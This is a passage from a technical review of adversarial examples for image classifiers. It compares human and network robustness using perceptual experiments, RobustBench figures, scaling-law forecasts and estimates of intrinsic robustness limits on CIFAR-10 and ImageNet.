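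The claim that adversarial examples are inevitable can also be used to question whether human vision is robust. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) cite the noise result of Ford and colleagues and suggest that, since people make mistakes, adversarial examples for people may be inevitable, though not necessarily the same images that fool networks. On this view, people seem robust only because nobody has found the right perturbations. An attacker can calculate the most damaging direction for a network from its weights, but nobody can do that for a brain. Fawzi and colleagues argued that robust human vision would rule out very smooth image generators, but they left the question of whether human vision is robust to experiments.

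Both versions treat a person as a fixed rule that gives each image one label, but real answers vary from one viewing to the next. Someone who presses the wrong button at random on 1% of trials has an error rate of 1% but no error region. To apply the theorems, one could define the region as all images the person mislabels on most viewings, but this region may be far smaller than the error rate suggests.

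Gaussian noise with σ = 0.077 on a 224 by 224 colour image has a typical ℓ2 length of 30. If there were a particular 1% of the noisy copies of an image that people usually mislabelled, at least half of all the copies would lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.18 from one of them. Nobody could see so small a change, so people would presumably respond to neighbouring copies in much the same way and make mistakes on far more than 1% of trials. If people easily recognise an image in such noise, the set of copies they usually mislabel must therefore be much smaller than 1%, or empty.

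Testing human vision also requires a definition of a mistake. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that if human judgement defined the true label, adversarial examples for people would be impossible by definition. They instead use the label people gave the original image and assume that a small perturbation does not change the true label.

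### Brief glimpses and long looks

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations designed to fool neural networks also affect people who see an image only briefly. They attacked ten networks at once, because perturbations that fool many networks are more likely to fool a new one. They also added a layer in front of each network to blur the image roughly as the eye does. The ℓ∞ limit on the perturbations was 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

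Each of the 38 participants saw a picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept its size and texture but made it nearly harmless to networks.

People made more mistakes with the real perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. Their first experiment has the same design and group sizes, so it is probably the same experiment and not a replication. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat or dog for an aeroplane, and they chose the attack's target class more often than chance. This shows that the perturbation carried some information about the target and did more than degrade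 the image.

With unlimited time, people generally recognised the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's feedback connections, which need time to act, may make people more robust, or that people may still be vulnerable to perturbations that researchers cannot find using these networks.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In the most informative experiment, with 389 participants, the attack had altered one version towards a class such as "cat" and the other towards a class such as "truck". Participants were asked about both classes for the same pair, so someone who always chose the clearer picture would score 50%.

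On average, people chose the version that the networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. At a budget of 2/255, they did so on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%. The human effect is small but statistically reliable. Although the perturbations influenced these choices, participants rarely misnamed the object in a single altered picture, even at 16/255.

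In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), participants guessed what label a machine had given to an attacked image. In one experiment, the attack changed only 2% of the pixels, near the border, and 87% of participants guessed better than chance. Because participants were predicting the machine's mistake, this result doesn't show that they would make the same mistake themselves.

In these experiments, people remained largely robust to perturbations of the sizes that defeat ordinary networks. But the experiments cannot establish that human vision is robust at those sizes, because they used only perturbations designed for networks.

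### Perturbations made with robust networks

Adversarially trained networks turned out to be much better for finding weaknesses in human vision. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used them to alter 224-by-224-pixel photographs. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

At an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations from an ordinary network and blending in a photograph of the target animal both had almost no effect at the same budget. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so unlike the perturbations of Elsayed and colleagues, these do not depend on brief viewing.

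This is strong evidence that people are less robust than researchers had assumed, but the budget is large. A change of length 30, spread evenly over the image, alters every pixel value by about 20/255. That length is five times the ℓ2 length of a 4/255 shift, the standard budget for ImageNet, and almost a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs (about 130). For classes spread evenly over the image cube, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues requires a change of length only 1.

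Networks may be labeling many of the altered pictures correctly. If an altered photograph of a dog looks like a frog to nearly everyone, "frog" is arguably its correct label. If so, Gaziv and colleagues found a route from one class to another, and a network that kept the label "dog" would be wrong. Pictures between the two classes have no agreed label. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) starts from the idea that people also disagree about images on a network's class boundaries, and uses such images to study and shift the differences between individuals.

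The networks predict human perception imperfectly, so the shortest perturbation that changes people's answers may be well below 30. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that a perturbation must be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as a robust network's. They treat their results as a lower bound on human sensitivity.

### How robust the best networks are

The usual test of a defended network is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised the record from 71.07% to 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Their network was 93.68% accurate without an attack. They trained it on 500 million images, most of which came from image generators, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000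 images.

ImageNet is harder, and researchers use half the budget. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give figures for four networks that they chose for their high robust accuracy:

| Network, ImageNet | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
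| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

These figures come from 1,000 images, so each has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

### Where scaling leads

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to the results. For generated images of perfect quality, the formula is

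loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. When the researchers converted the loss into accuracy, they found that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

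The paper's best network took more than 10²¹ operations to train, so this forecast extends the curve by almost nine orders of magnitude. E also applies only to adversarial training of one type of network. A different method could have a different E, whereas intrinsic robustness limits every method.

To find out what the missing 10% might be, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test images that their network got wrong. The people were right on about 64% of these images. If they would also have been right on every attacked image that the network got right, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly where the curve levels off.

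That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The attack targeted the network, so the 90.46% does not measure how people would do against an attack designed for them. The same people were about 25 points more accurate on the original images but still misread some, so the attack caused most but not all of their errors. Three researchers are also a very small sample.

More importantly, Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer recognisably showed the original class. One attacked picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to people. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers identified it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

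The usual assumption that a perturbation does not change the true label failed for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set at a limit of 8/255. When a perturbation changes what people see in an image and the network assigns the same new label they do, the standard benchmark counts an error, but the error-region definition does not. This difference appears only with very robust networks, because attacks on fragile networks succeed with perturbations much too small to change what the image shows.

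Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the test, which raises robust accuracy to 79.49% for the network and 96.46% for humans. This may be too generous to the network. When an attack produces an invalid image, a valid one within the same budget might also have fooled the network, but the test stops looking for it once the invalid image is removed.

### Networks against the estimated limits

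The main published estimates of intrinsic robustness also use CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They come from searches for regions that grow slowly. The table lists these estimates alongside the networks.

| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Risk without an attack | Robust accuracy or estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry's network | 12.7% | 47% |
| Best network in the 2021 comparison by Zhang and Evans | about 8% | 66% |
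| Record network of 2024 | 6.3% | 73.7% |
| Limit, errors anywhere (Prescott and colleagues) | 5.2% | at least 93.7% |
| Limit, errors where people disagree (Zhang and Evans) | 5% | at least about 91% |
| Limit, errors where people disagree (Zhang and Evans) | about 8% | at least about 82% |

The estimated limit of 93.7% is for a lower risk than the 2024 network's 6.3%. If images near the boundary of the best half-space follow a bell curve, enlarging that half-space to a risk of 6.3% lowers the limit to about 92.4%. The network is almost 19 percentage points below that. Intrinsic robustness uses the error-region definition and the benchmark does not, so the invalid images account for some of this gap, but at most about 7 points, which leaves at least 11.

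The true gap is probably larger, since the estimated limits may be too low and AutoAttack can miss errors. The strictest estimate in the table is 82%, at a higher risk than the network's, and even that is above what the network achieves. Concentration therefore does not yet limit these networks. The comparison isn't possible for ImageNet because the published searches cover images of at most 32 by 32 pixels.

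The half-space example also supports the case against concentration without relying on human vision. Nobody can measure how far a photograph is from the nearest image that a person would mislabel, but a formula gives the distance to a half-space.

### Whether training could close the gap

The gap leaves room for a more robust classifier with the same risk, but it does not show that any training method can find one. Human vision would be better evidence, because learning and evolution have actually produced it, but that evidence is only as strong as the claim that people are robust. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) qualify this claim in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, writing that networks are nowhere near as robust as people, "or at least the perturbations that fool neural networks do *not* fool humans".

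Veerabadran and colleagues list several reasons why people might be more robust than networks: richer visual experience, the use of vision for many tasks besides naming objects, a grasp of three-dimensional scenes, and feedback connections. They cite experiments in which networks became more robust when given something similar. None of these reasons involves a change in the distribution of photographs.

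Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric reason. They estimate how many dimensions a network's class region has, meaning the set of all images that the network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this region, they start from random static and adjust the pixels until the network is confident. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10. If a class region fills almost the whole space, any photograph is likely to be close to it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller class regions were more robust, but even the most robust had regions far larger than the sets of photographs.

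The measurement is partly circular. If static needs only a slight change for a network to classify it as a cat, the samples will still be mostly static and will vary in nearly every dimension. The comparison is also between everything a network accepts as a cat and existing photographs, although people would also accept drawings and noisy pictures of cats. In the researchers' simplified model, a random point is still about 7 away from a full-dimensional class region, four times the ℓ2 length of a shift of 8/255. The correlation with robustness is evidence that the size of these regions matters, but a training method that made networks more robust could also shrink the regions as a side effect.

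Making networks more robust has not given them the same boundaries between classes as people either. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet networks labeled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made to split it from another network. The average had to be 50%, because a person's choice always matches exactly one of the two networks. In a fairer test, 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.
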